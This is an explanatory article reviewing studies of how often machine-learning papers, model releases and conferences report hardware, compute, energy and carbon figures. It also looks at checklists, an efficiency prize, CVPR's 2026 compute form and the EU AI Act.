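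Hershcovich and colleagues counted language-processing papers in two ways and got different results. In one count, they ran an automated search of deep-learning papers from 2016 to 2022 in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of the field. The search used regular expressions (patterns of characters) to find statements about public model weights (a model's trained parameters), training time, energy, location and emissions. One match anywhere in a paper was enough to count it. The share of papers with a match for public weights rose from about 1% in 2017 to just over 4% in 2022. Matches for energy and emissions also increased but stayed rare.

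The researchers also read 100 random papers from EMNLP 2021, another language-processing conference, and counted borderline cases as reporting. Of these papers, 13% released their weights, 28% gave a training time, 3% gave a location, and none gave energy use or emissions. The shares for weights and training time were much higher than the program's, and the researchers attributed the difference to the program's inability to assess borderline cases.

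This method can easily go wrong. To find training times, the program looks for a word such as "trained", then "for" or "took" within about 20 characters, then a unit of time. It would match "We trained the model for three days on eight A100 GPUs" but miss "We trained the model on eight A100 GPUs for three days", because too many characters separate "trained" from "for". It would also match "training data for three days of weather", which has nothing to do with running time. Similarly, the pattern for emissions would count a paper that merely used the phrase "carbon footprint" but miss one that stated only "12 kg of CO2".

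In *Please Report Your Compute*, Sevilla and colleagues applied the strictest test, counting only unambiguous figures such as a number of FLOPs. None of the 2021 award winners at ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS passed it. Award winners are not a random sample, and the article does not give their number, so this result is not a reporting rate for the field.

Leaderboards often leave out efficiency figures too. In *On the Opportunities of Green Computing*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined 20 benchmarks on Papers with Code, a website that collected published scores. They counted how many models had a performance score, such as accuracy, and how many had an efficiency figure, such as operations, running time or parameters. On ImageNet, 931 models had a score and 480 had an efficiency figure. On ADE20K, a test of labelling every part of a picture, 206 had a score and 6 had an efficiency figure.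 Ten benchmarks, including all five for question answering, had no efficiency figures.

Zhou and colleagues summarise their counts by writing that over 80% of papers report accuracy instead of efficiency. The 80% appears to be a share of reported figures, not of papers, since they counted 2,662 accuracy scores and 616 efficiency figures. If every model with an efficiency figure also has an accuracy score, 23% of the models have an efficiency figure, or 8% without ImageNet. Some figures may be missing only because nobody copied them from the paper to the website.

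Asking authors for missing details after publication recovers little. In *Counting Carbon*, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023) tried to estimate the emissions of models from 500 papers published between 2012 and 2021. They emailed each paper's first author for any missing details about hardware, training time and location. They got enough information for 95 models from 77 papers, a response rate of 15.4%.

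### GPUs in language-processing papers

The best evidence of a change comes from 13,921 papers presented at the ACL, EMNLP and NAACL conferences between 2020 and 2025. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) looked in each paper for the hardware used, to test whether more powerful hardware was associated with more citations.

They first removed the papers' introductions and related-work sections, which often describe other people's hardware. They then used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to read the rest in passages of 3,000 characters and list the chips that the authors had used. Finally, they matched each name to a catalogue of chips, so "A100" counted but "GPU servers" did not.

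The share of papers that named at least one identifiable GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. The share that gave both the model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%. Among papers that named a GPU model, the share that also gave the number rose from about half to about 86%.

The team checked the language model against 400 hand-annotated papers. About 92% of the GPU names it listed were correct, and it found about 95% of the names the annotators recorded. It did slightly worse when both the name and the number of GPUs had to be right. Two people independently annotated 120 of the papers and agreed on the exact number of GPUs in 87.5% of them, so the number is not always obvious to human readers either.

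Most of the hand-annotated papers came from EMNLP 2025, and their authors had told the conference that they reported their compute. The check is therefore weak evidence of how often the language model errs on older papers or on papers without hardware details. But the two shares rose by 27 and 34 percentage points, and errors could produce rises that large only if they varied greatly from year to year.

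Changes in how researchers work could explain part of the rise. The percentages are shares of all papers, including any whose authors did not use GPUs. If more authors trained models on GPUs in 2025 than in 2020, more of them had hardware to report. Papers that rely entirely on a company's model lower the percentages. Their authors usually don't know which chips the company used, so these papers count as not reporting. Chen and colleagues think this affects recent years more, because more researchers now use such models.

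Reporting also varied by conference. Over the whole period, 54.8% of EMNLP papers and 50.2% of ACL papers named a GPU model, compared with 31.1% at NAACL.

Papers with authors from companies were about as likely to name a GPU as other papers. After adjusting for year, conference, topic and type of collaboration, Chen and colleagues found a difference of 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Commercial secrecy therefore doesn't seem to explain why so many papers at these conferences don't report their hardware.

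### Hardware is not consumption

Readers can work out the peak speed of a paper's hardware from the GPU model and count, but not how long the hardware ran. Among the 2025 papers that gave enough detail, the median setup had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion FLOP/s, equal to four A100s. A team could use four A100s for a ten-minute test or for a month of training.

Chen and colleagues also investigated whether they could measure consumption. They took 240 papers that reported GPUs, 15 from each combination of conference and year, and looked for a running time, a number of runs or a number of tokens as a sign of how much the GPUs were used. They found at least one of these in 92 papers (38.3%). They still could not calculate a common measure such as GPU-hours across the 92, because different papers reported different parts of the calculation.

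If the audited papers are typical, only about a fifth of all the papers both named a GPU model and gave some sign of how much the authors had used it (38.3% of 49.6% is 19%). This estimate is rough because the audit gave every conference and year equal weight, regardless of how many papers each had. The audit also covered only the passages that mentioned GPUs, so it could have missed training times reported elsewhere in a paper.

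### NeurIPS 2025 and robotics

McGinness and colleagues also used a language model to read papers, in their case the 5,285 in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. About 40% gave some measure of the computation their methods required, and about 1% mentioned environmental impact. The few papers that considered environmental impact did not report computation, power or carbon in a standard way.

Both questions were broad. The researchers told the model to answer yes if a paper reported "the computational cost of its methods", but they did not define cost. A training time or a number of FLOPs would presumably qualify, and so might a proof of how running time grows with input size. They told the model to answer yes to the environmental question if the authors had considered the carbon footprint or any other environmental impact. One sentence without a number could be enough, so the share of papers giving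 a carbon figure is probably below 1%. The review did not count energy figures separately.

The evidence that the language model answered correctly is weaker than in the study by Chen and colleagues, because McGinness and colleagues did not compare its answers with human ones. In their trial on 200 papers, the five strongest language models gave the same answers more than 90% of the time, but different models can make the same mistakes. The trial also hardly tested whether the models could tell if a paper mentioned the environment, because at a rate of 1%, only about two of the 200 papers would have done so. If the chosen model wrongly answered yes for one paper in 200, about half of the 1% would be errors.

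Robotics papers seldom mention the environment either. *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) surveys nearly 50,000 open-access papers from 2015 to early 2026. A language model again read the papers, and it had to support its answers with quotations. About 6% of the papers mentioned social impact, while ecological impact and sustainability each came up in less than 1.5%. These shares stayed nearly flat for a decade, even as the number of papers grew from 80 in the first quarter of 2015 to more than 3,100 in the first quarter of 2026.

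The survey counted even superficial mentions of the environment, including those about the effects of robots rather than of computing. It did not record whether papers reported their hardware, compute or energy use. It is evidence of how rarely roboticists discuss the environment, but only indirect evidence of how rarely they measure their own effect on it.

The robotics researchers reported their own emissions as about 390 kg of CO2-equivalent. They assumed that each request to the language model used 13 watt-hours, a figure from an earlier study. An average request had about 25,000 tokens of input and 750 of output. Under McGinness and colleagues' formula, with its default of 50 billion active parameters, 50,000 such requests would emit about 7 kg, less than a fiftieth of the published total. A survey of reporting would count either total as a disclosed carbon figure.

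### Model releases

Developers of well-known models began to disclose more and then reversed course. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, examined 754 models released between 2010 and the first quarter of 2025. The list came from Epoch AI, which selects models that were state of the art, highly cited or historically important. The researchers sorted the models into three groups:

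- Direct disclosure means that the developer stated the model's energy use or emissions, whether measured or estimated.
- Indirect disclosure means that the developer gave details of the training compute or released the weights, so that outsiders could estimate the impact of training or use.
- No disclosure means that the developer did none of these things.

Between 2010 and 2018, no developer on the list disclosed energy or emissions directly, and 17% of the models had indirect disclosure. Disclosure then became more common, and direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of the models released that year. It fell sharply afterwards, and by early 2025 most new models again had no disclosure.

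Luccioni and colleagues link the reversal to the spread of commercial models after the launch of ChatGPT. The share could also have fallen without individual developers becoming more secretive, if companies that had never disclosed anything released more of the models on the list.

The category of indirect disclosure is also loose. Anyone with a model's weights can measure the energy used to run it, but cannot determine from the weights alone how much energy was used to train it.

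Luccioni and colleagues looked for environmental disclosure among the 20 most popular models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Only one, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had direct disclosure, and three had indirect disclosure. Measured in tokens, 2% of usage went to models with direct disclosure, 14% to those with indirect disclosure and 84% to those with none. OpenRouter covers only part of all model usage, because many people use chatbots through the developers' own apps. Google, OpenAI and Mistral published figures for the use of their models later in 2025, too late for this count.

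Direct disclosures of training emissions sometimes omit energy use. Luccioni and colleagues list training figures for eleven models or groups of models, and three of the entries have emissions but no energy. One is Llama 3.1 405B, with 8,930 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. A reader cannot calculate how much electricity training the model used without knowing the carbon intensity of that electricity.

Less famous models rarely have emissions figures. Hugging Face lets anyone publish a model and enter its training emissions on the model's page. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023) covers all 170,464 models on the site up to March 2023. Only 1,417 of them, or 0.8%, had an emissions figure, and the share was no longer growing.

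About 1,293 of those figures, or nine tenths, came from AutoTrain, a Hugging Face service that trains a model for the user and records the emissions automatically. Many of the AutoTrain pages had no other documentation. About 124 other models, or one in 1,400, had figures that their creators had supplied some other way.

The remaining figures also had problems. Across the site, some creators used grams and others kilograms, and some entries were zero. After Castaño and colleagues filled in missing details by hand and removed undocumented, suspicious and repetitive entries, only about 50 models from outside AutoTrain remained.

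When developers publish no energy figures, weak estimates can spread widely. In April 2025, Luccioni and colleagues collected 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use. In 53 of them, the writer claimed that a request used 3 watt-hours or ten times as much energy as a Google search. The claim goes back to a 2023 remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. Hennessy did not work for OpenAI, and the energy figure for a search came from a 2009 Google blog post. Writers called for caution or more transparency in only 5 of the articles. The 3 watt-hour figure was about nine times the average that OpenAI's chief executive gave in June 2025.

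### Why the counts do not form one trend

The table sets out the main results.

| Study | What it covered | How the researchers counted | Share reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | 100 NeurIPS 2019 papers with experiments | Keyword search and reading | Hardware 46%, running time 45%, computation 17%, energy 1%, carbon 0% |
| Hershcovich and colleagues | 100 EMNLP 2021 papers | Reading | Training time 28%, location 3%, energy 0%, emissions 0% |
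| Chen and colleagues | 13,921 language-processing papers, 2020–2025 | Language model | GPU model about 30% in 2020 and 57% in 2025; model and number about 15% and 49% |
| Chen and colleagues, audit | 240 papers that reported GPUs | Reading | Any sign of consumption 38.3% |
| McGinness and colleagues | 5,285 NeurIPS 2025 papers | Language model | Computational cost about 40%, any environmental impact about 1% |
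| *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* | Nearly 50,000 robotics papers, 2015–2026 | Language model | Any ecological impact under 1.5% |
| Luccioni and colleagues | 754 notable models, 2010–2025 | Epoch AI's data and release documents | Energy or emissions 0% until 2018, with a peak of 10% in 2022 |
| Castaño and colleagues | 170,464 models on Hugging Face, to March 2023 | Automatic search | Emissions 0.8% |

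Reading the last column as a trend over time gives contradictory results. Hardware reporting would appear to fall from 46% in 2019 to 30% in 2020, and running-time reporting from 45% in 2019 to 28% in 2021, while reporting of computation would appear to more than double, from 17% in 2019 to 40% in 2025.

Differences between the surveys could explain all of these apparent changes. The 46% includes processors of any kind, while the 30% covers only chips that Chen and colleagues could match to their catalogue. Henderson and colleagues also replaced papers that had no experiments, which raises their percentages, while Chen and colleagues kept every paper in the total. The two figures for running time come from different fields. Henderson and colleagues counted running time separately from computation, whereas the 40% for NeurIPS 2025 probably includes papers that reported only running time.

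The same sentence can count as reporting in one study and not in another. If a paper's only information about compute, energy or carbon were "We trained the model on eight A100 GPUs for three days", the studies would probably treat it as follows.

| Study | Does the sentence count? |
|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | Yes, as hardware and as running time |
| Hershcovich and colleagues, program | No, because "trained" and "for" are too far apart |
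| Hershcovich and colleagues, reading | Yes, as training time |
| *Please Report Your Compute* | No, because it does not state the FLOPs |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, as a GPU model and number, and in the audit as a sign of consumption |
| McGinness and colleagues | Yes, as computational cost |
| Luccioni and colleagues | Yes, as indirect disclosure |

A reader can estimate the compute from this sentence. Eight GPUs running for three days use 576 GPU-hours. At a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s per GPU and a utilisation of 20% to 60%, that is between 1.3 × 10²⁰ and 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Without the words "for three days", this estimate would be impossible, but the paper would still count towards the 49% that gave the model and number of their GPUs in 2025.

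### What has risen and what has not

Chen and colleagues applied the same method to every year they studied, so their results are good evidence that language-processing authors now describe their GPUs much more often than in 2020. No comparable series exists for the rest of machine learning, or for GPU-hours in any field.

The evidence on energy and carbon is much weaker. Hershcovich and colleagues' program found an increase up to 2022, but from almost nothing, and its pattern for emissions also matched papers that only mentioned the subject. The figure of about 1% at NeurIPS 2025 is compatible with a small rise, a small fall or no change since 2019, because a sample of 100 papers is too small to distinguish a rate of 0.2% from one of 2%. All the counts rule out a large rise. If a tenth of the NeurIPS 2025 papers had discussed their carbon emissions, a language model would have had to miss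 nine in ten of them to count only 1%.

Detecting a smaller change would take far larger samples than the early studies used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1%, researchers would need nearly 5,000 papers from each of the two years. Language models make samples of that size practical, and McGinness and colleagues published their full prompt, so others could ask the same questions about earlier papers. They would also need to check many of the positive answers by hand, since a few dozen errors could hide a change of that size or make one appear.

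## Whether conference rules change what authors report

Conferences decide which papers to publish, so they could do more than anyone else to make authors report compute. Several of the largest now ask about it, but most require only an answer on a form, and authors may answer that they have not reported it.

### What the conferences ask

Language-processing conferences introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), a study of how authors filled it in, lists 19 items. Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each. Three items concern efficiency: a description of the computing infrastructure, the average running time of each approach, and the number of parameters in each model.

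The wording varied between conferences. In 2021, EMNLP and NAACL accepted either running time or estimated energy use, so authors could answer "yes" to that item without giving an energy figure. Three of the four conferences in the study also asked for the number of hyperparameter search trials, which is the H in the cost formula from *Green AI*, but none of the four asked for carbon.

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for these conferences, adopted this form's successor, the Responsible NLP Research checklist, which adds questions on ethics. On compute, the checklist asks whether authors reported the number of parameters, the infrastructure and the total computational budget, for example in GPU-hours. Readers can learn more about consumption from a total budget than from the average running time of one approach.

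NeurIPS has its own checklist, which authors attach to their papers. Robinson (2026), in *Causal Edit Serialization*, a paper on language models that edit text, reprints the current version. The item on compute asks whether the paper gives enough information about the computing resources needed to reproduce each experiment. According to the guidelines, a paper should state:

- the type of processor, whether it belonged to an internal cluster or a cloud provider, and the memory and storage
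- the compute for each experimental run, and an estimate of the total
- whether the whole project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for instance because of preliminary or failed runs

Authors can satisfy the last point without giving a number. Robinson answered "yes" to the item, listing GPU types, running times, GPU-hours and the cost of using a company's model. He acknowledged further preliminary experiments but left them out of the totals. That follows the guidelines, but a reader still cannot work out the development compute. If Olmo 3's developers had answered the same way, they could have left out 82% of their GPU-hours.

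*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules of eight conferences and found that they differ on reporting compute. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, asks authors whether they included the amount of compute and the type of resources. ICLR and COLM, a newer conference on language models, do not ask this, though authors may mention compute in a reproducibility statement.

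### What is compulsory

Authors had to complete the 2020 checklist to submit a paper, except at NAACL 2021, where they could leave items blank. They did not have to include any of the information in the paper itself. Reviewers saw the answers, but the conferences did not publish them, so readers could not compare an author's answers with the paper. Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the answers and reported that ACL would do so from 2023.

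NeurIPS rejects any paper without the checklist before review. But in its 2026 guidance for reviewers of papers on evaluations and datasets, it notes that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection.

The computer-vision conference CVPR tried a separate form in 2026. Authors had to submit it, but they only had to complete the hardware section and a final verification, which together take about five minutes. They could choose whether to report the compute needed to reproduce their main result, the total development compute, and logs of their runs. The organisers estimated that the section on the main result would take only 10 to 15 minutes.

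Authors could avoid even the hardware section. Three weeks before the deadline, CVPR clarified that authors who could not or preferred not to report computational data should submit the form with an explanation. Acceptable reasons included lack of time, competitive concerns and an employer's policies. Companies with the largest clusters may be the most likely to have such reasons, in which case the data will understate how much compute the field uses.

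### What authors answered

Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 completed checklists from EMNLP 2020 and from NAACL, ACL and EMNLP 2021. They started with all 13,655 submissions and removed withdrawn papers and those rejected without review. Across all items, 62.7% of answers were "yes". Running time was one of only five items for which fewer than half the answers were "yes".

Efficiency figures matter most when authors do not release their code, because readers cannot run it to measure efficiency themselves. Of the submissions without code, only 29.8% reported all the efficiency items and 21.2% reported none. These percentages exclude submissions that marked any item as not applicable.

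To see whether reporting had increased, the researchers used an earlier study in which Dodge and others read 50 random EMNLP 2018 papers and recorded what each contained. Ten items were similar enough to compare, and accepted papers from the four later conferences had a higher "yes" rate on eight of them.

The rates then stopped rising. Among items whose wording had not changed, and excluding the conference that allowed blanks, no item differed by more than 6.6 percentage points between conferences, and the largest average difference across items was 2.2 points. Magnusson and colleagues concluded that reporting had stagnated after an initial increase, but about a year is too short to establish a trend.

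### Why the comparison cannot show that the checklist worked

The 2018 figures come from people who read the papers, while the later ones come from authors describing their own work. Authors may tick "yes" because they intend to add the information later, interpret the item loosely, or want to finish the form.

Magnusson and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS 2019, where authors said their code was available for 38.8% of submissions. At least one reviewer confirmed this for 27.7% of submissions, or about 71% of the "yes" answers. If authors overstated another item by the same proportion, and 40% of papers included it both before and after the checklist was introduced, the self-reported rate would be 56%. Comparing the actual rate before the checklist with the self-reported rate after it would then show a rise of 16 points, although nothing had changed.

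Some authors probably did not read the items. Authors answered "yes" to every item in 664 submissions, about 6% of the total. Submissions with more "yes" answers generally had higher acceptance rates, but these 664 had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below their conference's average. The researchers suspect that some authors marked everything "yes" to get through a compulsory form as quickly as possible.

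The 2018 sample also had a bias in the other direction. It contained only papers with experiments, which have more to report, so it may have overstated how common reporting was. With 50 papers, chance alone could move a rate near 50% by about 14 points either way.

Even perfect measurements from both periods would not show whether the checklist changed reporting, because reporting could have increased without it. Strubell and colleagues and Schwartz and colleagues had called for such reporting in 2019, and papers from other conferences changed too. *Green Recommender Systems* (Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of papers describing their hardware at RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, rose from 19% in 2013 to 32% in 2023, though the sample was only 32 papers from 2013 and 47 from 2023. A better test would have the same people read papers from before and after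 a rule, at conferences that adopted it and at similar ones that did not.

The rise in GPU reporting from 2020 to 2025 also does not show whether conference rules change what authors report. Chen and colleagues used one method throughout, which avoids the problem of self-reports, but their data begin in the year the checklist appeared. If the first checklist had worked immediately, most of the increase should have come at the start. A longer rise could be explained by any one of the checklist's successor, slowly changing habits or the spread of research on large models.

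### Foundation-model papers

Hao and colleagues collected 34,828 papers accepted at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024 and identified 5,889 on foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They added several hundred rejected or withdrawn ICLR submissions, then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to extract hardware details from each paper. It found the number of GPUs in 16.5% of papers and an inference time in 12.9%. Their paper gives the share naming a type of GPU as 16.8% in one sentence and 24.2% in the next.

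These rates are probably too low. The researchers also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. Two people who read those papers found the number of GPUs in 172 of them, but GPT-4o mini found it in only 116. If the model missed the same proportion elsewhere, the true rate across all the papers would be nearer 25%.

For 140 of the papers that did report compute, the researchers could compare the number of GPUs in the paper with the number the author gave in the survey.

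| Number of GPUs in the survey | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More than in the paper | 65 | 46.4% |
| The same | 54 | 38.6% |
| Fewer than in the paper | 21 | 15.0% |

Authors explained that they had left some of their experiments out of the final paper, or had used several clusters and reported only the one they used for most of the work. A conference that checks only whether a paper gives a number of GPUs would pass all 140 papers, although almost half understated the hardware.

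Hao and colleagues write that conferences with compulsory questions tend to have higher reporting rates, and that the lack of such questions elsewhere probably contributes to the gap. The comparison is weak evidence that the rules themselves increase reporting, because the conferences with the most detailed questions specialise in language processing, and researchers in that field may differ from other machine-learning researchers in what they run and what they usually describe.

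### Prizes for efficiency

A conference can also reward low energy use. NLC2CMD, a competition at NeurIPS 2020, asked teams to build programs that turn English requests into commands for a computer's command line. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2021) describes two prizes, one for accuracy and one for the most energy-efficient program among the five most accurate. The main weakness of accuracy per joule is that a program can score well by using almost no energy, even if its answers are useless. Limiting the energy prize to the five most accurate programs prevented this.

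The organisers measured consumption with experiment-impact-tracker and included Tellina, an older program, as a baseline. The maximum accuracy score is 1.

| Entry | Accuracy score | Time per request (seconds) | Energy per request (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnum | 0.532 | 0.709 | 0.484 |
| Hubris | 0.513 | 14.870 | 12.037 |
| jb | 0.499 | 3.142 | 2.604 |
| AICore | 0.489 | 0.423 | 0.252 |
| AINixCLAISimple | 0.429 | 0.010 | No reading |
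| coinse-team | 0.163 | 0.452 | 343.577 |
| Tellina | 0.138 | 3.242 | 2.969 |

The results showed some large differences in energy use. Hubris used 25 times as much energy as Magnum and was slightly less accurate. AICore used about half as much as Magnum and scored 0.043 lower. A leaderboard of accuracy alone would have placed these programs close together without showing how much energy they used.

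The measurements were less reliable than they appear in the table. AINixCLAISimple looked up the most similar request in a collection of examples and returned the matching command, which took so little energy that the tracker failed to give a reading. It probably used the least energy of the five eligible programs, but it had no energy score. coinse-team's figures imply an average power of 760 watts, about a thousand times that of the leading entries, so at least one of those figures is probably wrong.

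The energy prize also used a measure that teams could manipulate. The organisers ranked entries by power, which is energy divided by time, and Magnum's team discovered that a program could lower its power by pausing. Magnum's program used 0.484 joules over 0.709 seconds, an average of 0.68 watts. Pausing for another 10 seconds without using more energy would have lowered the average to 0.05 watts, making the program slower without saving any energy. Agarwal and colleagues suggest measuring total energy instead, perhaps with an allowance for delays that users would notice.

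Participants questioned whether the prize was worthwhile. The programs used little energy per request, and training, which the organisers did not measure, may have mattered more. A wrong command can also delete a folder or start a long computation, so a small loss of accuracy could use more energy than an efficient program saves.

Nobody can tell from this contest whether the prize changed what the teams built, because there was no comparable contest without a prize. The two most accurate entries each combined several neural networks, a common way to gain accuracy that takes more computation. The team behind the lookup program wanted to see whether a simple method could score well. An improved version of the program, which the team failed to upload, scored 0.472, about 11% below the winner.

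With its 2026 form, CVPR also offered an "Efficient CVPR" badge and a "Compute Gold Star" to authors who completed the optional sections on compute. It planned to judge submissions against others on similar tasks, using measures such as compute per performance improvement. This ratio depends heavily on the baseline. A method that took 100 GPU-hours and gained 2 points would use 50 GPU-hours per point, but against a baseline 2 points weaker it would gain 4 points and use only 25 GPU-hours per point. CVPR therefore asks authors to compare their model with their strongest baseline, although a committee would have to know the field well to notice if they had chosen a weaker one.

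### Hardware and citations

Authors might hide modest hardware if they thought readers judged papers by it. Chen and colleagues tested how closely hardware and citations were correlated in 2,194 language-processing papers from 2020 to 2023 that stated the model and number of their GPUs. They measured each paper's hardware by the combined peak speed of its largest set of GPUs, and its influence by its citation rank among papers of the same year and topic.

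A tenfold increase in peak speed was associated with a rise of 3.52 percentage points in citation rank (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 5.77). That would move a paper from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 54th. Adding hardware to the statistical model explained only another 0.42% of the variation in rank. With a different citation ranking, the rise was 1.26 points and could have been due to chance.

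Each year, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of the total reported peak speed but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Of these papers, 14.5% were in the top 10% by citations, compared with 9.1% of the other papers.

Hardware may not explain even the small association. Well-known laboratories can afford more GPUs and would attract citations anyway. When the researchers adjusted for the records of the authors and their institutions, in a slightly smaller sample, the figure fell from 3.13 to 2.74 points. They also had no data on papers that did not report their hardware, so they could not tell whether disclosing it gains or loses citations. The results do suggest that authors who report using four GPUs rather than forty have little reason to worry that readers will hold it against them.

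### Who bears the burden

If a laboratory reports a small experiment on one GPU, reviewers may ask it to repeat the experiment with larger models before they accept the paper. Only a well-funded laboratory can afford to do so. If conferences required authors to disclose development compute, laboratories would also have to keep careful records, which is easier with dedicated engineers.

On the other hand, a reviewer who knows that a result took one GPU can see why the authors did not test a larger model, and can give them credit for achieving it with so little compute. Without that information, the reviewer may compare the score directly with one from a company that used a thousand GPUs. In guidelines that Hao and colleagues reproduce, COLM asks reviewers to remember that most researchers lack large-scale compute. COLM accepts that some small-scale findings will fail at a larger scale, but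 warns that those that would hold up will never emerge unless the conference takes a chance on them. Reviewers can follow this advice more easily if papers report their compute.

Disclosure also helps people with small budgets decide what to attempt. For a university course, Storks, Yu and colleagues (*NLP Reproducibility For All*, 2023) looked for papers whose results students could reproduce on one GPU. Of the 24 they considered, they reproduced 3 with reasonable time and effort. Long training was a common reason for failure. They note that reporting expected training time especially helps people who pay for computing by the hour.

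There is little evidence that reviewers punish disclosure. Magnusson and colleagues found that submissions that reported running time had an acceptance rate 4.3 percentage points above average, the largest advantage of any item. This does not prove that reporting helps, because careful authors may both report running times and write better papers. Hao and colleagues found that rejected ICLR papers used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but that the two distributions were very similar. Neither study recorded how often reviewers asked for extra experiments, the harm critics would most expect.

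CVPR kept its compute reporting form from reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them, so what poorer laboratories reported could neither hurt nor help them during review. The organisers planned to compare the reported hardware with review scores and decisions. If they find a strong link, they hope to use it to argue for giving under-resourced institutions more compute.

Competitions can limit the advantage of wealth more directly. NeurIPS asks reviewers of competition proposals whether the rules give groups with fewer resources a fair chance, for example by limiting compute or model size. Such a limit makes scores comparable at a known level of compute or model size, which a disclosure rule does not.

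### Legal duties to document energy use

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the conferences by making energy documentation compulsory. Article 53 and Annex XI require developers of general-purpose models to record the compute and time used in training and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that does not know the consumption may estimate it from the compute used.

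This duty, like the Act's others for these models, has applied since August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

The law requires developers to give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request, but not to publish it, so papers may still omit energy figures. An energy figure based on computational resources may also be just an operation count converted into units of energy.

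Under the Act, a company covered by the rule can no longer leave energy out of a paper on the grounds that it never calculated a figure. The Act doesn't apply to most authors at these conferences, because it exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.
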